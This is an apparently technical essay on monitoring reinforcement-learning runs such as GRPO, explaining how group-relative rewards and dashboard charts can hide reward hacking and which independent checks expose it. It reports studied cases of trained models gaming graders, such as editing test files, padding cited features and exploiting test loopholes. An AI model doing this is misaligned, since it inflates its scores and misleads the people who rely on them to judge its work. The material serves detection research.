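Rewards that only compare answers with each other don't correct a flaw that every answer shares. Suppose all eight research reports in a group cite invented sources. A judge that notices this must still rank the reports, and the top-ranked one gets an advantage of +1.53. The flaw can affect the reward only when a report cites real sources. A good judge can then rank that report first, and training can spread the improvement.

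Comparing answers with each other can strengthen a hack even when every rollout in a group already passes by using it. RLRR's hybrid reward still ranks these rollouts, and dividing by the spread enlarges the small differences between their bonuses. RLRR also keeps the advantage of any answer the grader accepts from falling below −0.001. In a group of eight successful hacks, the top one would get about +1.1 and the lowest −0.001, so the update would reinforce hacking, whereas a plain pass-or-fail reward would have no effect.

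Comparing answers may also make the judge's own biases worse. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open-weight judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters on pairs of chatbot answers. They rewrote the rejected answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, then asked the judge again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the answers and 9% when it scored them separately.

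Some of those rewrites may have been real improvements. A second test largely avoids this problem by using answers that all followed their formatting instructions, the only quality the judge was supposed to assess. Separate scores were tied in 85% to 93% of cases, but only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons were. In RL training, a judge that rarely declares ties would turn differences in tone between equally good answers into full-sized advantages. However, a judge that gives most answers the same separate score may also miss small but real differences. Tripathi and colleagues did not train policies on the judges' verdicts, so the flip rates can't be used to predict how often training would lead to a hack.

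Random errors do much less damage than a consistent bias. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.5 to 67.9. On average, such reversals change a win rate of w to 0.1 + 0.8w, which preserves the ranking of the answers. A preference for assertive answers, however, changes the ranking in the same direction at every step. Zhang and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders, which counteracts a preference for whichever answer comes first. It doesn't counteract a preference for assertive or longer answers, because tone and length stay the same in either position.

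A judge's bias can also distort the evaluation meant to detect it. After two passes through the training data, the best tournament version in *Tournament-GRPO* scored 55.1 on the research benchmark, compared with 50.7 for the best method that scored each answer separately. But the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model was the judge in both training and this evaluation, so a bias toward a particular style could have raised both an answer's training reward and its benchmark score. Yang and colleagues report that the method also worked with other judge settings, and they acknowledge that comparing answers does not eliminate judge errors.

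## What training dashboards show and how they mislead

People usually follow a training run on a dashboard, a page of charts that the software updates at every step. Some charts show the grader's raw scores, while others show numbers that normalization or filtering has already changed. The examples here come mainly from three open-source training frameworks, verl, RLinf and Hugging Face's TRL, and from Fireworks AI, which sells RL fine-tuning as a hosted service.

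### Loss

The loss is the negative of the training objective, which is computed from normalized rewards. According to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation, TRL multiplies each token's advantage by its probability ratio, averages the results over all tokens, reverses the sign and adds any KL penalty. By default, it makes one update per set of rollouts, so every ratio is 1 when the loss is computed, and the loss equals the KL penalty minus the average advantage. If all rollouts are equally long, the average advantage is zero, but the policy still learns because the gradient is not zero.

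A reported loss near zero confuses users. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a respondent multiplied the run's final KL divergence, 0.00055, by the penalty weight, 0.04, and got 0.000022, which almost exactly matched the reported loss. The size of the gradient stayed between about 0.06 and 0.12, which showed that the model was training. TRL now sets the penalty weight to zero by default, which removes even this small KL term from the loss.

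When rollouts differ in length, the loss depends partly on length. Suppose a group contains two passes of 100 tokens each, with advantages of +1, and two failures of 300 tokens each, with advantages of −1. The average over all 800 tokens is −0.5, so the loss is 0.5. If the failures shrink to 100 tokens each, the loss falls to zero even though the pass rate is the same.

Fireworks AI tells customers that a decreasing loss is normal and that a flat one may mean the model isn't learning. This is sound advice for supervised learning, where the loss measures error. *The post-training instrument cluster*, a practitioner's guide by von Csefalvay (2026), gives better advice for GRPO by recommending that practitioners ignore the loss trend and watch only for sudden jumps, which could indicate a numerical fault.

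### Mean and spread of advantages

Advantage charts also show values after normalization. The metrics code in ModelScope's *Source code for trinity.trainer.verl.utils*, adapted from verl, logs the mean, maximum and minimum advantage, and RLinf's *Training Metrics* lists the same three. Neither includes the standard deviation, which would add little when the software standardizes advantages, as verl's PPO code does.

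ModelScope's code averages over tokens, so under GRPO its mean advantage depends on length, as the loss does. In the example above, the mean advantage would rise from −0.5 to zero when the failures became shorter.

The maximum and minimum are slightly more informative. In a group of 16, a lone pass gets +3.75 and a lone failure gets −3.75. When nearly everything passes, most of the remaining mixed groups have one failure, so the maximum tends towards +0.25 while the minimum stays near −3.75. When nearly everything fails, the pattern reverses. But a single unusual group can set either value for a large batch, and both are zero once rewards are identical within every group.

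### Mean reward

TRL calculates the mean reward before normalization, so the chart still shows how high or low the rewards are. It adds up the scores from all the reward functions, using the developer's weights, and charts the average. It also charts each function's average separately.

Software built on verl often has two similar charts. *RLVR*, a guide to another training system called PSRL, describes "critic/score/mean" as raw task correctness and "critic/rewards/mean" as the shaped reward. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a length penalty subtracts 0.3 from every answer's reward at first and nothing later, while correctness falls from 70% to 50%. The mean shaped reward rises from 0.40 to 0.50.

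RLinf's documentation warns of a different distortion in simulated robot tasks. The "env/reward" chart normalizes the reward by episode length. If that means dividing by the number of steps, a success after 10 steps counts as 0.1 and one after 50 steps as 0.02, so the chart can rise because the robot is faster, even if it succeeds no more often. RLinf recommends "env/success_once", the plain success rate, as the truest measure of performance. This measure is absolute, but it still relies on the simulator's own test of success.

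Fireworks AI calls the reward curve the most important metric and interprets an upward trend as improvement. That interpretation is correct only as long as the grader scores rollouts correctly. The company also advises customers to read five to ten random rollouts every few epochs and check that high-scoring ones are actually good, which could reveal a hack. Its troubleshooting guide lists reward hacking as a possible cause when the reward rises and then crashes, but a hack that keeps working produces no crash, so customers who wait for one could miss it.

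### Reward spread and the share of zero-variance groups

Von Csefalvay calls the standard deviation of rewards within groups the most important GRPO metric and recommends an alert when it drops below 0.05. The guide uses TRL's "reward_std" chart for this, but its definition has changed. In version 0.22.1, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page defined it as the average of the groups' standard deviations, unless the user had chosen batch scaling. The newer documentation defines it as the standard deviation over the full batch. Swift, another training framework, still averages the groups' standard deviations.

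The two versions can disagree completely, because the variance over a batch has two parts:

batch variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

Suppose half the groups are all-pass and half are all-fail. The standard deviation within every group is zero, and so is every advantage. But the standard deviation across the whole batch is 0.5, the highest value a pass-or-fail reward can have. The recommended alert would not fire, even though the policy was learning nothing from the rewards.

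The threshold also means something different in each version. If every mixed group of eight has just one result that differs from the rest, an average within-group deviation of 0.05 means that about 15% of groups are mixed. The batch-wide deviation falls below 0.05 only when the overall pass rate is above 99.75% or below 0.25%.

TRL's "frac_reward_zero_std" reports the share of samples in groups where every sample got the same reward. verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, which covers training for image generators, calls the same measure "zero_std_ratio" and says that a value persistently above 0.5 indicates saturated rewards or badly calibrated difficulty. Neither metric separates all-pass from all-fail groups, although the software could do so by checking each group's mean.

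Fireworks AI automatically applies a similar test, stopping a job if all the rollouts in a full epoch receive the same score. It advises the customer to check that the evaluator isn't returning all zeros or all ones. The test would stop a run in which the model got the top score on every prompt by hacking the reward, but it would also stop one in which the model had mastered the tasks.

### Distance from the starting model, entropy and length

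Three other charts don't use the grader's scores, so they could in principle look different for mastery than for a hack, but no value on any of them identifies either one.

TRL logs KL divergence from the starting model only when the KL penalty is switched on, and the penalty is off by default, so the chart is missing from many runs. Von Csefalvay describes steadily growing divergence with rising reward as classic overoptimization, but a policy also moves away from its starting point when it learns a difficult skill. In the REINFORCE++ experiment described earlier, the run with the suspicious divergence did as well as the other run on a chat benchmark.

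Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. TRL averages it over the generated tokens. Entropy falls as the policy concentrates its probability on fewer tokens, whether those tokens lead to a correct method, a hack or a wrong answer.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (Aphale and Liu, 2026) describes a case where low entropy accompanied failure. Aphale and Liu gave a 3-billion-parameter coding model between 1 and 5.8 epochs of supervised fine-tuning, then trained each version with GRPO. The version with the most fine-tuning had the highest pass rate before RL, 18.7%, and the worst results afterwards. In one run, its pass rate on test problems fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2.0% at step 200, while its entropy fell by 62%. At a 2% pass rate, all eight attempts would fail in about 85% of groups of eight, assuming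 the attempts are independent.

Aphale and Liu propose entropy as an early warning, but it tracked the outcome only roughly. In the run they used to calibrate the warning, the version with 3.8 epochs lost 28% of its entropy between steps 10 and 150, while the version with 2.9 epochs lost 56%, yet the 3.8-epoch version had the lower peak score. A larger model from another family kept much higher pass rates under the same training and did not collapse.

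TRL also logs the answers' mean, minimum and maximum length and the share that reached the length limit. These charts would have shown the collapse in Yu's experiment, where answers shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens. Von Csefalvay suggests adding the correlation between length and reward, and comparing the rewards of truncated and finished answers, because cutting off a program can make it fail for reasons unrelated to the policy's method. A hack that leaves length unchanged will not appear on any of these charts.

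### Four situations compared

The table below gives idealized readings for four situations. In the first three, the grader is pass-or-fail and all rollouts in a group get the same reward. In the fourth, the grader is accurate and gives fractional rewards, which fall in every group from 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. All rollouts have the same length, and there is no KL penalty.

| Panel | True mastery | Saturated hack | Uniform failure | Falling quality, unchanged spread |
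|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, unchanged |
| Mean advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, unchanged |
| Spread of advantages | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, unchanged |
| Mean raw reward | 1 | 1 | 0 | Falls from 0.75 to 0.35 |
| Reward spread within groups | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.112, unchanged |
| Share of zero-variance groups | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0%, unchanged |
| Mean reward after filtering | No groups left | No groups left | No groups left | Falls from 0.75 to 0.35 |
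| Validation score from the training grader | High | High, if the hack works there | Low | Falls |
| KL divergence, entropy, length | No fixed reading | No fixed reading | No fixed reading | No fixed reading |
| Actual quality (not on the dashboard) | High | Low | Low | Falls |

Mastery and a saturated reward hack look the same on every chart based on rewards. The logged mean raw reward is high in both cases, but for the hack it overstates how well the model does the task. Uniform failure differs from them only in having a lower mean raw reward and validation score. A team that logs only advantages and reward spread can't tell the three apart.

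The last situation is easy to detect if someone charts the mean reward, because the reward level is missing only from the gradient. If the rewards were win rates within each group, their mean would stay at 0.5 and no reward-based training chart would change.

### Are absolute reward values meaningless?

Absolute reward values are meaningful for monitoring GRPO training, although von Csefalvay's guide calls them "meaningless" because GRPO normalizes advantages within groups. The guide is right about the update, which ignores any shift that a whole group shares.

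The guide gives the example of a group of four with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0 that later earns 1, 1, 1 and 1. The mean rises from 0.25 to 1, and the advantages fall to zero. If the rewards became 0, 0, 0 and 0 instead, the advantages and the spread would also fall to zero. The raw mean distinguishes the two outcomes, the first of which may mean to a team that training is finished and the second that it has failed.

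The guide's recommended dashboard is more sensible than this rule. It keeps mean reward among the three charts to watch constantly, but the guide warns readers to interpret it cautiously because it can rise while the model gets worse. The guide also tells readers to sample completions regularly.

The guide's rule holds for win rates within a group. But when a fixed grader scores each answer separately, changes in the mean score on the same prompts are still worth tracking.

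### How common zero-variance groups are

Zero-variance groups are common in practice, so these ambiguities affect ordinary runs. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K with four rollouts per prompt. In one 200-step run, every rollout failed in 54.75% of the 800 logged groups and every rollout passed in 14.50%, so 69.25% of groups had no variance. Early in training, that share often exceeded 75%. The run used a single random seed, so the exact figures may not be typical.

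Those numbers also mean that the average reward over all 800 groups must have been between 0.22 and 0.38, because each mixed group had a pass rate of 25%, 50% or 75%. A run in which every group was mixed could have the same average. Neither the average reward nor the share of zero-variance groups is therefore enough to determine the other.

Nie and colleagues estimated that, with two rollouts per prompt, 90% of groups had no variance in reward. As with Xin's rollouts, calculating this share from the average pass rate gave a figure that was far too low (56%), because the policy never solved 57.5% of the prompts and always solved 22.5%.

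The share of rollouts with near-zero advantage can grow during training. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to operate mobile apps, with nearly pass-or-fail rewards for actions such as pressing the back button. The share of rollouts with an advantage between −0.01 and 0.01 rose from 14% at the start to 48% later in training. The researchers attribute this rise to the policy becoming more deterministic, which produces both groups where every rollout passes and groups where every rollout fails.

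### The Advantage Collapse Rate

He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, propose the share of zero-variance groups as a standard diagnostic. Their Advantage Collapse Rate (ACR) is the proportion of groups in a batch whose reward standard deviation is below one millionth:

ACR = (number of groups with standard deviation < 0.000001) / (number of groups)

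They call it the first metric of its kind, but for pass-or-fail rewards it is effectively the same as "frac_reward_zero_std", which TRL already logged in version 0.22.1. Their main contribution is testing what the metric predicts.

Across six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, trained on 500 mathematics problems with eight rollouts per prompt, the average ACR ranged from 28% for the largest model to 45% for the smallest. It was 40% for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, where 24.8% of groups were all-fail and 15.2% were all-pass. In a separate coding experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 41.2%.

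They then compared 245 configurations that combined five model sizes, seven difficulty levels and seven group sizes. The average ACR over the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variance in final accuracy on a set of 500 problems. The fitted line was

final accuracy = 51.4 − 29.6 × early ACR

so an early ACR of 0.5 instead of 0.2 predicts an accuracy about nine points lower.

This correlation doesn't show how much collapse itself lowers accuracy. Small models fail more often, which produces all-fail groups and also leads to low final accuracy. Other results in the same paper show that a low ACR doesn't guarantee success. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.1 to 1.0, which makes answers more varied, cut the ACR from 0.46 to 0.08, but accuracy peaked at temperatures between 0.3 and 0.5. In one comparison, the 14-billion-parameter model had a higher ACR than the 7-billion-parameter one,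 0.36 against 0.15. One explanation in the paper is that a model too strong for its problems solves them every time.

He, Sun and colleagues also claim that loss curves and accuracy metrics miss advantage collapse. They are right about loss and partly right about accuracy. Accuracy can't show how many groups are uniform, but it helps show whether the uniform groups are passing or failing. The ACR can't show that, so a team needs to chart both accuracy and the ACR.

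### Treating all-pass groups as wasted computation

Researchers studying zero-variance groups mostly treat all-pass groups as computation that produced no learning. He, Sun and colleagues describe them as groups in which the model "succeeds uniformly on easy problems". That is a reasonable assumption for mathematics problems with a reliable answer checker. But a grader may also accept every answer in a group because they all use the same hack, and the proposed remedies make that case worse.

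Their remedy, AVSPO, adds made-up rewards to a uniform group before computing its mean and standard deviation. In an all-pass group the made-up rewards are all below 1, so the mean falls below 1 and every real answer gets a positive advantage. Suppose the groups have eight answers each, and every answer in the batch passes by using a hack. The ACR is then 1, AVSPO adds eight rewards evenly spaced from 1/9 to 8/9 to each group, and every hacked answer gets an advantage of about +0.81, compared with zero under plain GRPO.

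Nie and colleagues use a simpler remedy, giving every pass an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the group. This restores the reward level to the update but also reinforces every hack in an all-pass group at full strength. Hu, Cheng and colleagues add fixed rewards of 0 and 1 to each group, which again lowers the mean of an all-pass group below 1.

The remedies improved accuracy in the experiments. With four rollouts per prompt, Nie and colleagues reached 73.8% on GSM8K, compared with 28.4% for standardized group advantages, averaged over seven seeds. With eight rollouts the gap was much smaller, 85.8% against 81.7%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, AVSPO raised accuracy from 58.6% to 60.8% when applied only to all-pass groups, and to 67.2% when applied to both all-pass and all-fail groups. That baseline may be unusually weak, though, because ordinary GRPO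 lowered all six models' scores on GSM8K, including this model's, which fell from 80.2% to 49.8%.

A team that adopts one of these remedies should therefore have more confidence in its grader than plain GRPO requires.

### Averages over the groups that survive filtering

Dynamic sampling can also make dashboards misleading because it removes groups whose responses all receive the same reward before training. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* advises users who enable dynamic sampling to monitor "filtered_reward", the average reward over prompts whose rewards vary. This metric describes the data the policy trains on, but it is a poor measure of the policy's performance.

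With a pass-or-fail reward and 16 rollouts per prompt, filtering removes groups in which every rollout passes or every rollout fails, so each remaining group has between one and 15 passes. The average reward after filtering is therefore between 0.0625 and 0.9375, even if the policy fails or passes on almost every prompt.

The filtered mean, which leaves out prompts whose rollouts all get the same reward, can also hide a collapse. Suppose the policy passes every rollout on 60% of prompts and has mixed results on the other 40%, with an average pass rate of one half. The mean over all rollouts is 0.8 and the filtered mean is 0.5. If the policy then starts failing every rollout on the first 60%, perhaps because it picked up a formatting error, the full mean drops to 0.2. The filtered mean is still 0.5, and the share of zero-variance groups is still 60%.

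NeMo RL also logs how many rounds of generation it needed to fill a batch. This number rises as uniform groups become more common, but it too is affected equally by all-pass and all-fail groups, so it would not change in the example above.

The reward scale can also mislead. NVIDIA's example settings convert rewards from a range of 0 to 1 into a range of −1 to 1. A chart drawn after this conversion shows a 50% pass rate as zero, which someone used to the original scale might read as total failure.

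### Validation scored by the training grader

A validation chart measures the policy on prompts kept out of training, but the scoring is often the same as in training, so the chart is less independent than it looks. In PSRL, one function returns both the "score" used as the reward and the "acc" value shown on the validation chart. If that function has a loophole, the policy can learn to exploit it during training and then exploit it on the validation prompts too.

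Fireworks AI charts the reward on held-out data and the gap between it and the training reward, and says that a large gap suggests overfitting. A policy that has memorized answers to its training prompts, for example, will earn a lower reward on held-out prompts. A small gap is less informative, because a hack that works on any prompt will raise both rewards together if the same evaluator scores both sets.

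For the seven hacking policies in *hacktrace*, a validation chart based on the visible tests would have shown near-perfect performance, even though the policies failed the full set of tests on almost every problem.

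## Absolute measurements to track beside the relative ones

Logging the raw reward shows when the grader's scores fall overall, but it can't distinguish a successful reward hack from a better policy, because both raise the scores. To tell them apart, a team needs a second measurement that isn't used in training.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold score. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by this model, then trained a policy on a proxy's score. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score climbed at first and then fell.

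"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" fits the gold score, which comes from a separate reward model standing in for human judgment, with the formula d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The formula puts the peak at log d = α/β − 1, but estimating α and β requires gold scores, so it can't replace measuring them. KL divergence alone is also a poor substitute, because picking the best of many samples reached similar scores with much less divergence than RL did.

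Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that the KL divergence a proxy can support grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train it, so ten times as much preference data supports about 2.3 more nats. A team can use this to plan a run, but not to tell whether a particular run has passed its peak.

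Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) studied two newer cases in *STAR-GRPO*. Their method gives each rollout a second score alongside the training score, and reduces the rollout's influence on training when the training score is suspiciously higher.

In the first case, the policy and the reward model had different vocabularies, so the same token number stood for different text in each. A faulty interface passed the policy's token numbers straight to the reward model, which therefore scored different text from what a user would read. Tian and colleagues call the resulting score the deployed score. The canonical score comes from the same reward model, but only after software decodes the answer into text and tokenizes it again for that model.

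A policy trained on the deployed score hacked it, raising it from −1.894 to 9.641 in 855 steps, above the 8.9 that a reference answer earned. That run logged only the deployed score, so the change in its canonical score is unknown. With STAR-GRPO, the canonical score rose from 3.121 to 4.902 and the deployed score ended at −0.570. Ordinary GRPO trained on the canonical score ended with a canonical score of 6.123, so the choice of score may have mattered more than STAR-GRPO.

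In the second case, a 4-billion-parameter model learned to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against a rubric that listed criteria for each question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 served as an independent judge.

| Measurement | Ordinary GRPO | STAR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.564 | 0.549 |
| Independent judge's score | 0.271 | 0.317 |
| Gap between the judges | 0.294 | 0.232 |
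| Criteria credited only by the training judge | 24.6% | 22.0% |

Anyone choosing between the two models by training score would have picked the one the independent judge rated worse. Each method had only one run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Tian and colleagues also prove that no test based on a single score can reliably detect inflation. Any set of scores could come from honest answers, or from worse answers whose scores a hack has raised enough to make up the difference. A second score helps only if the hack affects the two scores differently, because raising both equally leaves the gap between them unchanged.

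### Raw reward by component and environment

The easiest measurement to take is the average of each reward component in each training environment, calculated before any filtering. It shows drops that an overall average hides. If the pass rate in mathematics drops from 0.7 to 0.4 while a hack raises the coding pass rate from 0.5 to 1.0, the average of the two rises from 0.6 to 0.7.

*A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes a small run that shows why the absolute reward level matters. The policy had to write 20-character summaries, and the reward was minus the distance from that length. Soon every answer ran to the generation limit, so the spread of rewards and the advantages fell to zero. Perfect summaries would also have had no spread, but their reward would have been 0, while these rewards were far below 0. The KL divergence rose at first, but the KL penalty then pulled it back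 to about 0.05, where it looked harmless. The title calls this reward hacking, but it was a collapse, because the policy earned a low reward.

Even an accurate score can hide a hack if it combines several qualities. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. The rules are small programs, so software can calculate exactly which features of the request determined the decision. One deliberately flawed grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, and the model learned to cite far too many.

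The researchers then tested the hacked model on real access rules it had never seen. Its combined score, 0.779, was the highest of any version because it cited 96.5% of the features that mattered. But its precision, the share of cited features that mattered, was 0.702, tied for the lowest. Charting the score's two parts separately would reveal the padding that the combined score hid.

A hack that fools the correctness component still raises that component's chart.

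### All-pass and all-fail groups

A team can chart the shares of all-pass and all-fail groups separately, before dynamic sampling discards them. A growing all-fail share suggests that the tasks are too hard or the grader is broken. A growing all-pass share can mean that the model has mastered the tasks or that it consistently exploits the grader.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested a grader that checked only whether the model had written the right decision, "allow" or "block". Nearly every rollout passed, and 137 of 150 training steps produced no learning signal. Explanation quality went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change small enough to be chance. In a repeat on different software, one run with this grader ended 0.094 below a run trained on the exact score. A run that had learned to pad its citations ended about as far below. The flawed grader gave near-perfect scores throughout.

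A high all-pass share is therefore a reason to apply a stronger check to those prompts.

### An anchor set with a frozen grader

An anchor set consists of fixed prompts, reference answers and grader versions. At each checkpoint, the policy answers the prompts and the same grader version scores its answers, so changes in the score come from the policy or from sampling noise. The grader also rescores the reference answers to test the grader. If their scores change, someone has changed the grader or the software around it.

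A fixed reference point also makes arbitrary reward scales easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning models, standardizes parts of its reward using means and spreads measured once, on the reference policy's answers.

Suppose the average reward falls from 0.75 to 0.35. Standardizing each batch by its own mean and standard deviation gives an average of zero both times, which hides the drop. If we keep using the original mean of 0.75 and standard deviation of 0.112, the standardized average falls from zero to −3.6. Keeping the scale fixed helps people reading the logs, although GRPO still removes the overall reward level when it computes advantages.

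An anchor set scored by a frozen copy of the training grader can detect forgetting or a change in the grader. It can't detect a hack that works on any prompt, and neither can a validation chart scored by that grader. Small sets are also noisy. With 300 prompts, one answer per prompt and a pass rate near 50%, the standard error is about three percentage points.

### Win rate against frozen reference answers

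For tasks without a correct answer, a team can save answers from the starting policy and have a judge compare new answers with them, counting each tie as half a win. Unlike the average win rate within a group, the win rate against the saved answers can rise or fall with quality.

The result of comparing a trained model with its starting version depends heavily on the judge's instructions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for a model trained on medical rubrics. A panel of three frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them.

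On seven-point scales, the panel without rubrics rated the trained model about one point higher for completeness but nearly three points lower for conciseness. It also rated the model lower for factual correctness and relevance. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, so adding material was the easiest way to raise the score. A win rate judged with the training rubric would not have shown the declines in the other qualities.

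A stronger judge can also be fooled. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors, describes policies trained with reasoning models as judges. The policies' outputs also fooled the separate judge meant to measure true quality, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing test.

### An independent check on held-out prompts

An independent check scores the policy with a different method from the training grader, on prompts the policy has never trained on. For code, the check might be a complete hidden test suite, and for written answers, a judge from another model family. The check's score must have no effect on the weights.

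*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which the training grader's acceptance rate on test problems rose from 69.5% to 99.4% while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern, and each used only 320 training responses. The starting policy was already exploiting the grader often, which may explain why the change happened so quickly.

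A check also needs prompts of suitable difficulty. In *VeriGate* (2026), a model was trained on scores for its reasoning steps. Those scores rose quickly while final-answer correctness stayed almost flat, and the paper interprets this as reward hacking. But the test used only selected hard prompts, on which even ordinary GRPO's correctness stayed near zero. Flat correctness on such prompts can't show whether the policy got worse at problems it used to solve.

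### The gap between the grader and the independent check

If the training grader and the independent check score the same answers, subtracting one score from the other gives the gap between them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures this gap every 20 training steps, using the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The paper treats a widening gap as the sign of hacking, because a constant bias in either judge can't change the gap.

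The gap between reward and quality can reveal a problem even when quality is improving. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only correct formatting. The format rate reached 0.97, while accuracy rose from 0.183 to 0.260 in one run and to 0.225 in another. Someone watching only accuracy would see progress, although training on correct answers reached an accuracy of 0.444.

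A large gap is not always harmful, as Arunkumar and colleagues found with three of their graders:

- The grader that rewarded padding gave the final model 0.940 in one run, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.
- A language model judge overrated the starting policy, 0.884 against a true 0.731. The trained model reached a true score of 0.865, almost the same as with the exact reward.
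- A grader with one access rule missing underrated its two final models during training, at 0.619 and 0.458. Their true scores were 0.875 and 0.840.

The judge and the outdated grader gave wrong absolute scores but usually ranked answers correctly, and GRPO relies mostly on the ranking. The padding hack lowered quality in all ten repetitions on other software, though by much less than in the original runs.

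Mahmoud and colleagues use a more sensitive version of the gap. Every 25 steps, they find the rubric criteria that the training grader has newly credited and calculate the share that all three panel judges reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the medical grader, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, but nothing in its training reward showed that training should stop.

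The gap misses any error that both checks share, such as a preference for the same confident style.

### Simple behaviour counts

Scripts can count how often the model edits test files, exits a program early or reaches the length limit. These counts take little enough compute to run on every rollout, and they work well for catching known hacks.

The choice of behaviour to track matters because some behaviours change in similar ways in hacked and healthy runs. In two runs with the padding hack, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6. The explanations became shorter, as they did in healthy runs, so a word count would have looked normal. Length was also ambiguous in the first *STAR-GRPO* experiment, where the hacked policy reached the 2,048-token limit by step 235, but the policy trained with STAR-GRPO also ended with long answers, averaging 1,872 tokens.

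Policies can also switch to a hack that nobody is counting. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models with three known loopholes, including editing the test configuration file and using an object that counts as equal to anything. When they closed two loopholes for a policy that already hacked, between 85% and 91% of the remaining hacks used the third. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls chasing individual features this way unsustainable.

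### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a coding policy learns to edit the tests it has to pass. The numbers below are invented. They assume that the training grader accepts every correct answer, so the gap equals the hack rate. They also assume that the hack works equally well on held-out prompts.

| Measurement | Step 0 | Step 200 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean advantage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
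| Mean raw reward | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| All-pass groups | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| All-fail groups | 10% | 7% | 1% |
| Anchor set, frozen training grader | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Win rate over starting policy, training grader | 50% | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| Win rate over starting policy, independent check | 50% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Independent pass rate | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Gap | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Accepted answers that fail the independent check | 8% | 27% | 68% |
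| Rollouts that edit a test file | 4% | 19% | 64% |
| Average length in tokens | 420 | 415 | 410 |

Every measurement that uses only the training grader looks like steady improvement. The independent pass rate stays at 0.55 until step 200 because the first hacks replace answers that would have failed. By then the gap has quadrupled. The independent pass rate falls only later, when hacks start replacing real solutions. The rate of test-file edits rises as early as the gap does, but it would have stayed near 4% if the policy had found a different hack.

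Scoring the same answers with both checks also reduces noise. With 300 answers at step 0, the standard error of the gap is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with about 4.0 points if each check scored a separate sample of 300.

### Which signals give early warning

Beigi, Jin and Huang looked for signs of hacking before it became common. They kept a fixed set of programs that passed the flawed training tests but failed the full tests. At each checkpoint they asked the policy whether each program was correct, whether the training tests would accept it, and how to exploit those tests. Two other models scored the replies from 0 to 5. The warning score is the share of programs for which all three replies scored at least 4.

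This warning score crossed 0.35 near step 124. About 40 steps later, near step 164, hacking reached 25% of rollouts in two consecutive evaluations. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of rollouts were hacks, those with a high score averaged a hack rate of 37% 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low score. The researchers chose the 0.35 threshold after seeing the data, so there may be less warning in a new run.

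The independent check, the pass rate on the full tests, was about as early. It peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and later fell to 0.12, while the pass rate on the training tests climbed to 0.86. Its lead over the hack rate probably came from partial failures, which lowered the pass rate, whereas the hack rate counted only programs that scored below 0.1 on the full tests. But recognizing a peak takes a few more evaluations, so the practical lead was shorter than 64 steps.

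The warning score measures what the policy has learned about the loopholes, which can differ from how often it exploits them. When Beigi and colleagues switched an already hacking policy to an accurate reward, the hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. After they restored the flawed reward, the hack rate rose to 25% in 22 steps. A high score can therefore warn of a relapse, but an alarm based on it would also go off during healthy training.

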